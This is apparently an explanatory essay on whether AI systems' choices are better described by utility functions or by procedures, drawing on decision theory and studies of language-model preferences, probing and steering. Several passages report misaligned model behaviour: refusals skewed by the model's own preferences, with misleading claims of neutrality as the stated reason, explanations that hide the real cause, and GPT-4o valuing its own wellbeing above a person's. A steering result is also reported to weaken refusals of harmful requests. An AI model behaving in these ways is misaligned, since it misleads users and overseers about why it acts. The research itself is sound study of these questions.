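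For an AI system, an analyst may also be able to read the program. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who holds a very strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and judge from his confidence that he will. Calling makes sense either way. If we could see that she estimated her chances from the cards and called because they were above 50%, we would conclude that she wanted money. But we would have to be sure that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really was her estimate of that chance. We could also watch what she did when she knew Bob's hand, since the two goals would then lead to different choices.

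### When a procedure looks like a utility function

Even if an analyst knows that a system makes no mistakes, its choices may not show whether a utility function or a procedure describes it better. On the dispatching agent's earlier menu, where no two jobs differed in lateness by one or two hours, the two-hour rule and every formula with an exchange rate above about €6.67 per hour fitted every choice. More choices from the same menu would not help, because the rule and these formulas agree on every pair it contains. The analyst would need another reason to prefer one, such as its having fewer free parameters.

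Models can also mimic each other when they have nothing obvious in common. In 2017, Thorsten Pachur, Renata Suter and Ralph Hertwig simulated choices between gambles using several heuristics, then fitted cumulative prospect theory to those choices. Although the heuristics didn't transform payoffs or weight probabilities, the fit produced values for all of prospect theory's parameters. These values reflected differences between the heuristics, such as how each one used probabilities.

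For example, one heuristic is to choose the gamble whose worst payoff is higher, and another is to choose the gamble whose best payoff is higher. Neither uses probabilities. In the weighting formula from the previous section, we can set γ to 1, the utility of money to the amount in euros, and δ, the parameter that raises or lowers all the decision weights, to an extreme value.

| Gamble | Value if δ = 0.001 | Value if δ = 1,000 |
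|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of €100, otherwise nothing | €0.89 | €99.99 |
| 10% chance of €20, otherwise €10 | €10.00 | €19.91 |

Prospect theory predicts the second gamble when δ is 0.001, matching the worst-payoff heuristic, and the first when δ is 1,000, matching the best-payoff heuristic. An analyst who read δ as a trait would describe the worst-payoff chooser as extremely pessimistic about their chances and the best-payoff chooser as extremely optimistic, although neither had considered the chances.

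Pachur, Suter and Hertwig argue that if each heuristic leaves its own pattern of parameters, an analyst can use the pattern to detect the heuristic. They showed that this could work both in simulations and with real choices. In their view, the parameters measure which information affects a choice, but not necessarily attitudes. They also discuss how prospect theory is limited in capturing the choices that heuristics produce. For example, it can't reproduce the dispatching agent's cycle.

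Perfectly consistent preferences don't settle the format either. Some representation theorems derive both an agent's degrees of belief and its utilities from its choices. They show that if the agent's preferences meet certain axioms, it chooses as if its degrees of belief were probabilities and it maximised expected utility. The philosopher Lyle Zynda pointed out in 2000 that the same preferences also fit an agent whose degrees of belief aren't probabilities, if it combines them with its utilities in a different way.

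In his example, each probability p becomes 9p + 1, so the new degrees of belief run from 1 to 10. Suppose a dispatcher thinks there is a 75% chance that a road is open. One job pays €40 if the road is open and nothing otherwise, and another pays €25 either way. If utility equals pay, the jobs' expected utilities are 30 and 25.

On the new scale, the degrees of belief are 7.75 for open and 3.25 for closed. One rule that works is to multiply each utility by its degree of belief, add the results, and subtract the sum of the utilities. The first job scores 310 − 40 = 270, and the second scores 275 − 50 = 225. Each score is nine times the expected utility, so the two methods always rank the options the same way.

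Most people would choose the first description because it is simpler. That is a reason to use it, but it isn't evidence that the dispatcher stores probabilities rather than numbers from 1 to 10. The ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of what the dispatcher will do. It does matter for the claim that the dispatcher's beliefs obey the laws of probability, because its choices also fit a description in which its beliefs don't obey them.

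### Agents and devices

If behaviour can't prove that a system has a goal, it might still make a goal more or less probable. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, calculate that probability. They call a system a device if we describe it by how it reacts to its inputs, and an agent if we describe it by what it is trying to achieve. They build one model that averages over many possible devices and another that averages over many possible agents, and treat the two as equally likely at the start. The probability that the system is an agent is then

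P(agent) = L(agent) / (L(agent) + L(device))

where L is the probability that each model gives to the observed behaviour.

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. An agent tries to reach one of the balloons by the shortest route but sometimes makes a mistake.

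Suppose the triangle moves right five times along an empty corridor, with one balloon ahead of it and three behind. The device model starts with no information about how the triangle reacts to an empty cell, so it gives each of the four directions an equal chance and updates after each move. The probabilities it assigns to the five moves are 1/4, 2/5, 3/6, 4/7 and 5/8, which multiply to 0.018. The agent model gives a quarter of its weight to the balloon ahead. It starts with no information about how reliable the triangle is, so its probabilities for that goal are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6, which multiply to 1/6. A quarter of that is 0.042, and the other three balloons add almost nothing. The probability that the triangle is an agent is 0.042 / (0.042 + 0.018), or about 70%.

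The next table shows their results for longer paths. The numbers are negative logarithms of the likelihoods, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Path | Device | Agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a distant balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
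| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
| The same path, if agents may change goals | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |

Most of these verdicts match what an observer would say, and an inefficient route can still count as goal-directed if the balloon is hard to reach. But the last two rows describe the same path, and the triangle becomes an agent only because the researchers allowed for agents that change their minds. The verdict on random movement is also odd, since neither description predicts such movement well and the method allows no third answer.

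We also can't infer the mechanism from the probability. Orseau and colleagues discuss a network from AlphaGo, a Go-playing program. The network chooses moves without searching ahead. It only reacts to the board, so it is mechanically a device. But describing it that way takes a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the target" are about equally simple.

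### Measuring how well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score in place of a probability. It measures how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than random guessing does:

score = average of [ln q(action) − ln(1/n)]

Here n is the number of actions available, and q is the probability that the best goal-based prediction gives to the action the system took. When there are several decisions, their scores add up. To make the predictions, the researchers find the most random policy that achieves each possible level of success at the goal, from worst to best. They use the most random policy to avoid assuming more about the system than the goal requires. The score uses whichever of these policies predicts the system best. The researchers call this score maximum entropy goal-directedness.

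In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8. The average of ln q is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

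A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because we can predict its behaviour perfectly from the goal of getting cheese once we know that it does the opposite. This mouse is another example of the anti-rational planner. MacDermott and colleagues note that systems that do worse than chance could get negative scores. That would distinguish the two mice, but it assumes that a system that reliably misses the cheese isn't trying to get it.

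The dispatching agent follows the same rule without error on two sets of choices, but its score depends heavily on which set it is offered. On the menu without gaps of one or two hours, the formula pay + 10 × hours overdue predicts every pick, so the agent gets the maximum of 0.69 per choice. On its original cycle, where the best-fitting utilities do no better than a coin toss, its score is 0 for any goal that depends only on which job it takes.

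The score also depends on how the analyst defines the goal. If the goal may depend on the actions themselves, every system that never acts at random gets the maximum score, because "do exactly this" is then a permitted goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend measuring goals over something else, such as the state of the environment, and say that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very informative. If the analyst leaves out what the system is really pursuing, the score can be misleadingly low.

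A high score also doesn't mean that the analyst has found the right goal. In one experiment, researchers calculated the best policy for a small grid world and then enlarged the area that counted as the goal. The score for the true goal fell, because more policies reach a large area by chance. But when they used the method to search for a goal, the score stayed high. The best policy heads for the nearest part of the area, so it looks like a determined attempt to reach those few squares, even though reaching any part of the area would have met the true goal.

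### Can behaviour separate agents from non-agents?

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, question an assumption behind both methods, that goal-directed behaviour is a special kind of behaviour. The intentional stance is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In their version, an observer imagines an environment that the system might believe it is in, and a signal that indicates success. The observer may attribute that belief and goal to the system if its behaviour makes the signal as likely as possible to occur at least once in that environment.

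They prove that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial, since any behaviour is optimal if success is certain or impossible. They also show that exactly the systems that never act at random have an interpretation under which only their actual behaviour is optimal. A system that flips a coin to choose between two actions has no such interpretation, because if the random mixture is optimal, taking either action every time is just as good. The dispatching agent, a thermostat and a falling stone all pass this stricter test, so it doesn't pick out what most people would call agents either.

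When a system's memory is limited, a random policy can be the single best way for it to pursue a goal. Suppose a driver wants the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether they have passed the first. A driver who always turns off takes the first exit, and one who never turns off misses both. The best the driver can do is turn off with a probability of 1/2 at each exit, which gives a 1/4 chance of taking the second. An observer therefore has to decide what a system can remember before judging whether its random behaviour is the best way to pursue a goal.

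Their framework adds another ambiguity, because it doesn't separate goals from beliefs. The dispatching agent might ignore a two-hour gap because it doesn't care about small delays, or because it believes the clock can be wrong by two hours. An observer may attribute either the indifference or the belief to the agent.

The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), says its results call into question whether a method that begins with well-defined classes of agents and non-agents can, in principle, tell them apart. Orseau and colleagues use such a method, but they accept that every physical system can be described as an agent or as a device, and they call their probability subjective because it depends on what the observer already knows and assumes. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether anything justifies one observer's list of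 possible agents and devices over another's.

The dispatching agent shows how much can depend on those lists. Suppose an observer has seen all its choices from the menu without gaps of one or two hours. In case the system is a device, the observer lists ten rules that put lateness first, with thresholds from 0 to 9 hours, and considers them equally likely. The rules with thresholds of 0, 1 and 2 hours fit every choice. In case the system is an agent, the observer lists ten formulas that value an hour of delay at €1 to €10, and the four from €7 upwards fit. The probability that the system is an agent is then 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.3), or 57%. A second observer lists 20 formulas, up to €20 per hour, of which 14 fit, and gets 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3), or 70%. Both observers saw the same choices, and every rule and formula on either list that fits those choices predicts the same pick from every pair on the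 menu.

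## Testing the two descriptions on new behaviour and inside the model

On every pair in the menu without gaps of one or two hours, the dispatching agent's two-hour rule gives the same choice as any formula that values an hour of delay at more than about €6.67. To distinguish the rule from these formulas, the analyst has to offer pairs from outside that menu, some of which are much more useful than others.

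### Choices that separate the models

Suppose the analyst favours the formula with w = 8. A job that is three hours overdue and pays €10 then scores 34, and a job that is not overdue and pays €50 scores 50, so the formula predicts that the agent will take the second job. The rule predicts the first, because the gap in overdue time is more than two hours. The agent does take the first job.

This refutes w = 8 but is little evidence against the utility function, because any w above 13.33 predicts the choice and also fits the earlier menu. If the analyst raises the difference in pay from €40 to €400, any w above 133.33 predicts the same choice, and a high enough exchange rate will do so for any finite difference.

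A pair of jobs with a smaller gap in lateness makes a better test. Job B is two hours overdue and pays €10 less than job A, which is not overdue, and the agent takes A. A linear formula predicts this choice only if w is below 5. Every linear formula that fitted the menu has a higher w, so this one choice rules them all out.

A utility function doesn't have to be linear, though. If the first two hours of delay were worth €5 in total and the third €40, the function would predict both new picks. To rule out this explanation too, the analyst can return to the original cycle.

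| Choices offered | What the agent's picks refute | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours against €40 | Any w below 13.33 | A larger w |
| 2 hours against €10 | Every linear formula that fitted the earlier menu | A utility that is curved in lateness |
| A or B, B or C, C or A | Every utility function over the three jobs | Only a finer description of the jobs |

The analyst should test the rule equally hard. If the agent had taken B over A, the analyst could have lowered the threshold to one hour, which also fits the earlier menu. A switch caused by pay alone would be harder to explain away. Suppose one job was three hours more overdue than the other, and the agent chose it until the other paid €30 more. No rule that checks lateness first allows this, whatever its threshold. A rule that checks pay first and ignores differences up to €30 allows it, but also predicts a switch at €30 when the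 gap in lateness is six hours. If the agent switched at €60 in that case, neither order of checks would fit, but a formula that values each hour of lateness at €10 would predict both switches.

The analyst should therefore look for a pattern of choices that one model must produce and the other can't produce with any parameter values.

### Do preferred outcomes make a model work better?

For a language model, new behaviour can include more than choices between new pairs. If a utility function describes what a model pursues, it should predict how well the model works when good work would bring about a preferred outcome. Zhou and Ackerman tested this in June 2026 on the seven models whose choices their fitted utilities had predicted accurately.

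Each model wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese passages into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, a model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which entry was better. They saw each pair in both orders, didn't know which outcome was at stake, and could declare a tie.

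There were 8,400 such pairs. The researchers ran three further comparisons to check that the entries could vary in quality and that the judges would notice. One added an appeal to do the work as well as possible. Another told the model that it was "world-class" at the task rather than "skilled". The third compared a competition in which winning would fund something harmful with one that had no stated outcome. The last column of the table counts the combinations of model and task, out of 28, in which the first version won significantly more often.

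| First version against second | Share won by the first (95% interval) | Significant wins |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% (48.7–53.6) | 0 |
| Appeal for effort against none | 76.8% (71.8–81.8) | 25 |
| "World-class" against "skilled" | 61.2% (57.1–65.7) | 10 |
| Harmful outcome against none | 40.5% (35.7–45.3) | – |

The models' preferences made no detectable difference to the quality of their work. The models did no better work when they had a chance to save 1,000 lives than in a competition with nothing at stake. The judges declared ties in 54% of the high–low pairs. The percentages exclude these ties, so any effect across all the pairs would be even smaller.

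Zhou and Ackerman checked several other explanations. The models could have done better on high-ranked outcomes, because their entries for those outcomes were no better than ordinary ones, and the appeal for effort produced clearly better entries. The appeal made incident reports 66 words longer on average, while a high-ranked outcome added fewer than two. Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't produce an effect either.

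Wider gaps in utility did not reliably come with higher win rates either. The tenth of pairs with the widest gaps had the highest win rate, 57.3%, but the rates for the other tenths rose and fell without a pattern. An experiment with only very wide gaps would show whether the 57.3% was due to chance.

These results count against a general utility reading, on which the same numbers determine everything a model does. But that reading predicts better work only if we also assume that the model can improve its work and expects better work to bring about the outcome. The appeal for effort supports the first assumption. The second is less certain, because the model may not believe in the sponsor, and the essay prompt told it to focus solely on the topic. Still, harmful outcomes lowered the quality of the work in a similar prompt, so the models didn't simply ignore what they were working for.

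A short procedure would fit all four rows of the table: meet the standard the prompt asks for, hold back if the work serves something harmful, and otherwise ignore the stakes. Since this procedure was written to match the table, it needs to be tested on new prompts. One test could add the appeal for effort to a prompt with a harmful outcome. If the model checks for harm first, the appeal should make little difference.

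A defender of the utility function can reply that the quality of a model's writing is a poor test of its preferences. People save their effort for things they care about because effort takes time and energy. Developers train language models to write well for every user, so a model may have no habit of saving effort, even if its preferences affect its choices between options. Zhou and Ackerman accept that preferences might show in settings they didn't test, and left out the latest frontier models because of the cost.

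### Advice, refusals and performance

Decisions of that kind follow models' preferences. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier models from two unnamed developers to rank 72 possible donation recipients. They then observed the models in separate conversations, without telling them to act on their preferences.

| Behaviour | Relation to the model's ranking |
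|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to support | Correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 recipients | Correlation of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to give advice | More refusals for lower-ranked recipients (0.57 to 0.83) |
| Answering reading questions to earn a donation | Slightly better for preferred recipients in two models, worse in one, no clear relation in two |
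| Longer tasks that require acting over many steps | No significant effect |

The first correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because asking a model which recipient to support is close to asking which one it prefers. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. The refusals are better evidence, because the user asked for the same kind of help each time and the models refused more often when they ranked the recipients low.

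The results for task performance mostly agree with Zhou and Ackerman's. One exception is *Value Leakage* (2026), which reports that when a task leads to a donation, how long models persist depends on who receives it. Preferences may therefore affect whether a model keeps going even when they don't affect how well it writes.

Preferences can also seem to change when a model goes from answering a questionnaire to playing a game. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how much models cared about a partner's payoff and about the environment, first from standard preference questions and then from their moves in strategic games. Every model put a high weight on the environment in the questions, but the games implied a much lower one, and the weight on the partner's payoff was also lower. A utility function with weights fixed by the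 questions would therefore mispredict the models' moves in the games.

### Answers without a menu

*Utility Engineering* had reached a more favourable conclusion about new behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum, and checked whether the answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. For the largest models, it was in more than 60% of cases. With ten possible answers, guessing would succeed 10% of the time, so the utilities predict more than replies of "A" or "B".

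However, a procedure could produce the same agreement. A model that always named the most famous painting would do so in both formats, and the fitted utilities would then rank the paintings by fame. To tell the two descriptions apart, the analyst would need questions in which the most famous option did not have the highest utility.

The researchers also changed the preferences of Llama 3.1 (8B) by training it to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. Language models played the assembly's members, using profiles drawn from US census data. Llama's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Its free answers matched its top-ranked option 36.6% of the time before the training and its new top-ranked option 30.0% of the time afterwards.

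Mazeika and colleagues take this to mean that the model mostly continued to use its utilities. That follows only if the training changed which options ranked highest. If most favourites stayed the same, free answers unaffected by the training would match them just as often. A more informative measure would be how often a free answer moved to the new favourite when the favourite changed.

### Finding a utility in the activations

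Researchers can also look for utilities inside an open-weight model. As a language model processes text, its layers compute large sets of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights chosen to predict something of interest. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict the fitted utilities from the activations that each outcome produced. In larger models, the probes were nearly as accurate as utilities fitted directly to the choices. The researchers concluded that the models contain representations of utility.

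A probe can find a quantity that the system never uses. The dispatching agent's program has to store each job's lateness and pay to compare jobs. A probe that adds the stored pay to ten times the stored hours of lateness will compute the formula with w = 10 perfectly, even though the program never adds the two.

Researchers can go further by changing the activations and observing whether the choices change. If nothing changes, the quantity probably plays no role in the choice, at least at that point in the processing. But even a successful change needs careful interpretation. Suppose the agent is choosing between two jobs:

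| Job | Hours overdue | Pay | Probe's score | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, as stored | 0 | €30 | 30 | Y |
| X, pushed along the probe's direction | 1 | €30.10 | 40.1 | X |
| X, with €40 added to its pay | 0 | €70 | 70 | Y |
| Y, unchanged throughout | 3 | €10 | 40 | – |

Pushing along the probe's direction means changing each stored number in proportion to its weight, here one hour for every ten cents. The agent switches to X because the gap has fallen to two hours, so it now chooses by pay. But the push has also raised X's score just above Y's, so the switch seems to confirm the formula. Adding €40 to the stored pay instead raises the score much more but does not change the agent's choice. To show that a system uses a total, the analyst therefore has to raise the total in several ways and find that each has the same effect.

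Researchers also need to compare the push with a random one of the same size, since any large disturbance might change a model's answers. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) did this with a Qwen model that could draw its answer from either of two documents. Without a push, the model used the second document about half the time. Among answers that clearly used one document, pushing along the direction that predicted the model's choice raised the second document's share to 74.7%, and pushing the other way lowered it to 32.2%. Random pushes left it between 51.0% and 52.3%.

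The direction that best predicts a choice may still be a bad one for changing it. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied conflicting instructions in Llama 3.1 (8B). Steering with the direction that best separated the cases scored only 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition, while steering with the average of four other directions scored 0.530. Researchers also have to check that a steered model still produces coherent text, because in one setting the automatic scoring gave a respectable 0.276 even though 98.3% of the outputs were loops of repeated text.

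### Changing what a model prefers

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, applied both methods to preferences. They fitted utilities to choices between tasks by Gemma 3 (27B) and Qwen 3.5 (122B), then trained a probe to predict the utilities. On tasks from topics left out of training, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.83 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen.

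This alone doesn't show that the probe had found a preference. As the post *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* explains, a model may represent only that a task is a maths problem, and a probe that detected this would still predict the model's preferences if the model happened to like maths. The researchers therefore kept the tasks the same and changed the preferences by telling Gemma to play an evil character. The probe normally scored harmless tasks above harmful ones, but for the evil character it scored the harmful ones higher. When they trained a similar probe on a separate model that only encoded the text of the conversations, that probe's scores didn't reverse.

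They then added the probe's direction to Gemma's activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. The chance that Gemma chose a task rose from about 1% to 99% as they went from the strongest push against it to the strongest push in its favour, while random directions had no effect.

This is much stronger evidence for a process reading than a good fit to choices is, because it identifies a direction inside Gemma that affects which task the model picks. It is less clear that the direction represents a utility. It also distinguished true statements from false ones, and steering with it weakened the model's refusals of harmful requests. It may represent something broader, such as whether text is acceptable for the character the model is playing.

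The result is also consistent with a procedure, since a model that compared tasks only on this quantity would respond to steering in the same way. It does count against one simple procedure, a strict veto on harmful tasks. Steering worked about equally well when one task was harmful and the other harmless, but a model with a veto should have rejected the harmful task however strongly the researchers steered towards it. However, the weaker refusals suggest that steering may also have stopped the model from recognising the task as harmful, in which case the model could still have a veto.

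### Steering attitudes to risk

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, had earlier changed how willing Gemma 2 (9B) was to gamble. They first had the model make 3,000 choices between gambles that could pay $0, $50 or $100. After each choice, they offered the chosen gamble against a new random one, so gambles the model preferred appeared more often. They used these frequencies to estimate how strongly the model preferred each combination of probabilities, then looked for a direction in the activations that predicted these estimates.

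Adding this direction made the model more likely to take the risky option in four well-known problems, such as choosing between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. Subtracting it had the opposite effect. A direction calculated from contrasting words, such as "danger" and "safety", had little effect on its choices.

Steering the model along the direction taken from the choices also changed how it rated and described 150 real risks, such as bungee jumping and cheating in an exam. When the researchers steered the model towards risk-seeking, it more often described them as "slightly risky" or "a minor offense". The steering may therefore have changed how much risk the model accepts, how much risk it thinks there is, or both. In the first case, a utility function would have to change to fit the new choices, but in the second, different beliefs could produce them with the same utility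 function.

The map can also show violations of expected utility theory that no choice of utilities can explain. Suppose the model is indifferent between $50 for sure and a 60% chance of $100. Expected utility theory then requires it to be indifferent between a 50% chance of $50 and a 30% chance of $100, whatever its utilities for money. On the map, this means that lines joining equally good gambles must be straight and parallel. Prospect theory allows the lines to fan out.

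Zhu and colleagues found that neither theory matched the pattern on Gemma's map, and suggested that models of human choice may not apply to language models. Their evidence against prospect theory is weak because they compared the maps by eye and used fixed parameter values for the theory instead of fitting them to Gemma's choices. When Marks and Vollberg fitted the parameters, versions of prospect theory described the choices of eight of their nine language models better than the alternatives. The two studies used different language models and gambles, so their results don't directly conflict. A fairer test would be to fit prospect theory to half of Gemma's 3,000 choices and use it to predict the rest.

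### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning may not show how they chose. Suppose a language model did the dispatching and wrote, "C is four hours later than A, so I'll send the driver to C." The sentence matches the two-hour rule, but a formula with w = 10 also selects C, and the model could have written the sentence even if it had made the choice some other way.

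The analyst can test the written reason as a hypothesis. They can offer a job that is four hours later but pays €1,000 less, since the reason implies that pay doesn't matter at that gap. They can also change "four hours" to "two hours" in the model's reasoning and let it continue. If it now compares the pay, the sentence affects the choice. If it still picks C, it may have ignored the sentence, or it may have checked the original list and noticed the error.

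Existing results give good reasons to test explanations this way. In the partner-choice example, GPT-4.1 cited compatibility when only the chooser's gender had changed. In the study by Slama and colleagues, the reasons models gave for refusing also depended on the recipients. Three of the models called the choice a personal decision in 51% to 61% of refusals about the recipients they liked least and 96% to 99% of refusals about those they liked most. They claimed that they had to stay neutral in 27% to 30% of the first group and 1% or 2% of the second. An analyst who believed the claim of neutrality would miss that the models made it mostly about recipients they ranked low.

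A model's reports about its feelings can be just as misleading about its choices. Marks and Vollberg found that eight of nine models rated gains as more intense than losses of the same size. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, gave wins of £6 to £12 the highest possible rating on average, but rated equally large losses only about halfway down the negative side of the scale. This difference largely disappeared in the models' choices. The ratings also didn't explain the choices reliably better than the amounts of money did.

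Most of the choice data in these studies came without written reasoning. Slama and colleagues kept reasoning to a minimum, and Zhou and Ackerman turned it off for their main experiment. An analyst can't recover the missing reasoning by asking the model to reason in a second run, because reasoning may change the choice, as it changed the models' aversion to risk in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment.

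## Whether conclusions about welfare and safety depend on the description

Suppose an assistant has to pick job A, B or C for the dispatching agent and wants the one that is best for the agent. It knows that the agent takes A over B, B over C and C over A, and that the agent drops A and takes B when all three are available.

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond revealed preference*, proposed a criterion for ranking options when choices conflict. One option ranks above another if the chooser never takes the second when the first is available.

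| Jobs compared | What the agent takes when both are available | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A from the pair, B from all three | None |
| B and C | B from the pair, B from all three | B above C |
| A and C | C from the pair, B from all three | C above A |

B is the only job with nothing ranked above it, so the assistant should pick B. This answer depends on the three-way choice, because with the pairs alone, A would also rank above B and the ranking would be a cycle.

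The assistant might instead have a theory about why the agent chooses as it does. Perhaps only lateness matters to the agent, but it can't detect gaps of two hours or less and uses pay to decide between jobs that seem equally late. On that theory, C is the best job, B the next best and A the worst. When the agent took B from all three, it could tell that A was less overdue than C, but it couldn't tell that B was too.

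Or perhaps the agent cares only about pay, and its builder added the lateness check for the customers' sake. A is then the best job for the agent and C the worst. The agent gets what it wants when it takes A over B and B over C, but the check makes it take C over A and drop A when all three are offered.

| Assumption | Choices that count as mistakes or constraints | Best job |
|---|---|---|
| None about what matters to the agent | None | B |
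| Lateness matters, and the agent perceives it coarsely | A over B, B over C, B from all three | C |
| Pay matters, and the builder imposed the lateness check | C over A, B from all three | A |

All three accounts fit the same four choices, and further choices of the same kind would not separate them.

### Welfare with and without a model

Economists disagree about how to proceed in such cases. Bernheim and Rangel's approach is model-free, because they take no position on how the choices come about. They describe their criterion as the most discerning one that never overrules a choice.

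In 2016, Bernheim argued that economists should not presuppose "true preferences" that exist before people choose. He thinks people probably weigh the different aspects of an outcome only when they have to choose, and may weigh them differently next time. If the price someone will accept for an object varies from $3 to $5 depending on how the question is phrased, Bernheim concludes only that the object is worth between $3 and $5 to them.

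Rubinstein and Salant (2009), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioral Datasets*, start from the opposite assumption, that a person has one ranking that reflects their welfare and that irrelevant details distort it. The analyst proposes how the distortion happens and works out which rankings could have produced the data.

This can overturn a preference that a person expresses every time. In one of their examples, someone ranks four options as c, b, a, d on one occasion and as d, b, a, c on another, putting b above a both times. The analyst assumes that anyone who reverses two options also reverses everything between them. This rules out c, b, a, d as the true ranking, because the second report reverses c and a but still puts b above a. Only c, a, b, d and d, a, b, c are consistent with both reports under this assumption, and both rankings put a above b. If the true ranking is c,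 a, b, d, the first report swaps a and b, and the second reverses the whole ranking.

The dispatching agent's models also overturn the model-free rankings. The lateness model ranks C above B, and the pay model ranks A above C. In *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, Manzini and Mariotti argue for the model-based approach while acknowledging its problems. One advantage is that people's choices can show some models to be wrong. In *Categorize then choose*, they prove that people who sort options into categories before choosing can never show certain patterns of reversal. Rees-Jones (2024) says in *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis* that researchers increasingly model both people's welfare and the forces that lead them to choose unwisely.

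However, a model that fits may be wrong about which choices are mistakes. Bernheim warns that economists reason in a circle if they identify mistakes by comparing choices with true preferences, and infer true preferences from the choices that aren't mistakes. To avoid this, he defines a choice as a mistake if the chooser misunderstood the options, given the information they had, and would have chosen another available option without the misunderstanding. An American in London who looks left and steps in front of a bus meets both conditions.

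To apply this definition to the lateness model, the assistant could display the gap between B and C in minutes, in case the agent had missed it. If the agent then took C, its earlier choice of B would count as a mistake. The pay model is harder to test this way because it doesn't attribute any misunderstanding to the agent. Switching off the lateness check would make the agent choose by pay, but that would only show what a different program does.

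Bernheim would also be suspicious of a hidden preference that no setting could reveal. He imagines an economist who claims that Norman, who never orders salad, really prefers it but is ruled by habit. If nothing would break the habit, Bernheim sees no reason to believe that salad would make Norman better off. The same principle excludes the strangest explanations of a system's behaviour, such as that its planner always does the opposite of what it wants.

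But it is still a principle about what counts as good for someone, and choice data can't establish it. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded from their theorems that an analyst who wants to infer preferences has to supply normative assumptions that observation can't provide. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* finds the same kind of assumption at the centre of the economists' dispute. The approaches differ mainly in whether they infer welfare from the axiom that what is good for a person doesn't depend on context, or from the axiom that the person is sovereign.

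### Is there an inner rational agent?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to searching for undistorted preferences at all. They think the search requires treating a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that nobody has explained this inner agent's psychology.

In one of their examples, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug and could sell it valued it at $7.12. The difference seems irrational, since both groups could leave with the same things, but it doesn't follow that $7.12 is too high or that $3.12 is too low. Infante and colleagues accept that some cases are easier. If two energy companies sell the same product, choosing the more expensive one is a mistake, because price ranks the options independently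 of the customer's judgement.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the search by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether attitudes are coherent, not how they were produced. This defense doesn't require an inner agent. But it doesn't help much with the assistant, because "C, B, A" and "A, B, C" are equally coherent rankings. The dispatching agent's program compares both lateness and pay, and neither comparison is a better candidate for the real agent.

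In *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bouacida and Martin (2020) found that two model-free approaches typically left little ambiguity about what to select from each set of options in standard laboratory and field datasets. They were checking Rubinstein and Salant's complaint that model-free rankings are usually coarse and become coarser as data accumulate, since each new choice can contradict an old one.

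That answers the complaint about coarseness for human choices like those in the datasets, but it doesn't show that the selected option is the best one. For the dispatching agent, the criterion selected only B, which both models ranked second. An assistant that can't decide between the models might still pick B as a hedge, because it isn't the worst job under either model, but that isn't evidence that B is best.

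### How many lives for one?

The best-known claims about AI systems' values rely on exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o was willing to trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They obtained these rates by fitting a curve to the utilities of outcomes such as "N people from country X":

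U(N) = a ln N + b

The parameter a determines how strongly utility rises with the number of lives, and b differs between countries. If two countries have the same a, N lives in one are worth one life in the other when ln N equals the difference between their b values, divided by a.

Suppose Japan's b exceeds America's by 1.15. If a is 2, one Japanese life is worth 1.8 American lives. If a is 0.5, it is worth ten. Both models have the same preference between single lives, but the one with the lower a responds less to the number of lives. A high exchange rate can therefore come from indifference to how many people live as much as from favouritism towards a country.

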